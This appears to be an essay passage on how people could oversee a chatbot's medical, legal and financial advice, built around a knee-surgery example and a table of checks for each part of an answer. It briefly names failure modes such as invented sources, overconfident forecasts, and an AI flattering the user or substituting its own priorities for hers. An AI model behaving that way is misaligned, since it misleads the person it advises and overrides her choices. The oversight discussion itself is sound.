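A general-purpose chatbot gives advice on knee problems, divorces, pensions and quarrels with neighbours, and a good record on one of these is weak evidence of how well it will do on the others. If a company sorted decisions into 200 kinds and wanted 500 reviewed cases of each, it would need 100,000 reviews by people with the right expertise. It could start with the kinds where bad advice does the most damage, and keep the AI from giving firm recommendations on each of the other kinds until it had reviewed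 enough cases of that kind. Users would find the chatbot less helpful, at least at first.

Adding reviewers wouldn't be enough, because reviewers also need to know what the person asking wants. The chatbot would have to ask, and the reviewer would have to see the reply. Giving some cases to two reviewers separately would also help. If the reviewers agree with each other no more often than they agree with the AI, their objections may reflect their own preferences rather than the AI's mistakes.

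### The knee advice, part by part

The chatbot told the woman with the sore knee to put off the operation without asking what mattered most to her. It could instead make its recommendation depend on her aims. Here is an invented version:

> If you want the best chance of less pain without the risks of surgery, I suggest putting off the operation and doing a proper course of physiotherapy. If you mainly want a quick recovery, the Finnish trial gives no reason to expect more from this operation than from a sham one. If your main concern is your knee catching, and it still catches after three to six months of physiotherapy, it would be worth asking the surgeon again, because some specialists would then consider operating.

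A surgeon can check each of these sentences against the evidence without meeting the patient. The patient herself decides which aim is hers, but the chatbot still chooses which aims to list, so it should ask her whether it has left one out. Surgeons may disagree about the last sentence, but a trial could study the particular group of patients they disagree about.

Some people will like this answer less because they wanted to be told what to do, so a company that judged the change by thumbs-up ratings might drop it. This kind of answer also doesn't suit emergencies, when someone with chest pain needs a plain instruction to call an ambulance. For a decision that can wait a few months, the extra reading seems a minor drawback.

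The table sets out how someone could oversee each part of the original answer.

| Part of the answer | Available check | Delay | Likely failure | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** the trial found about the same pain and function after ten years | The published trial | Minutes | An invented source or a wrong figure | Compare every cited figure with its source automatically, and have a person check a sample |
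| **Explanation:** the tear may not be causing the pain | Existing studies, or a new trial that sorts patients by the state of their cartilage | Minutes for existing studies, years for a new trial | A plausible story that ignores another cause | Have the AI name the best rival explanation and what would tell the two apart, and have a specialist review a sample |
| **Forecast:** the knee will probably feel much the same in five years with or without surgery | Trials that compare the two choices, and results from many similar patients | Minutes for existing trials, five years for new patients | Too much confidence, or a forecast that doesn't fit this kind of patient | Require a probability, follow patients up and score the forecasts in groups |
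| **Recommendation:** put off the operation | None for the last step, though she can check the evidence behind it and say what she wants | No later date settles it | Telling her what she wants to hear, or putting the AI's priorities in place of hers | State the recommendation conditionally on her own aims, have a clinician check the evidence for each condition, and leave the choice between aims to her |
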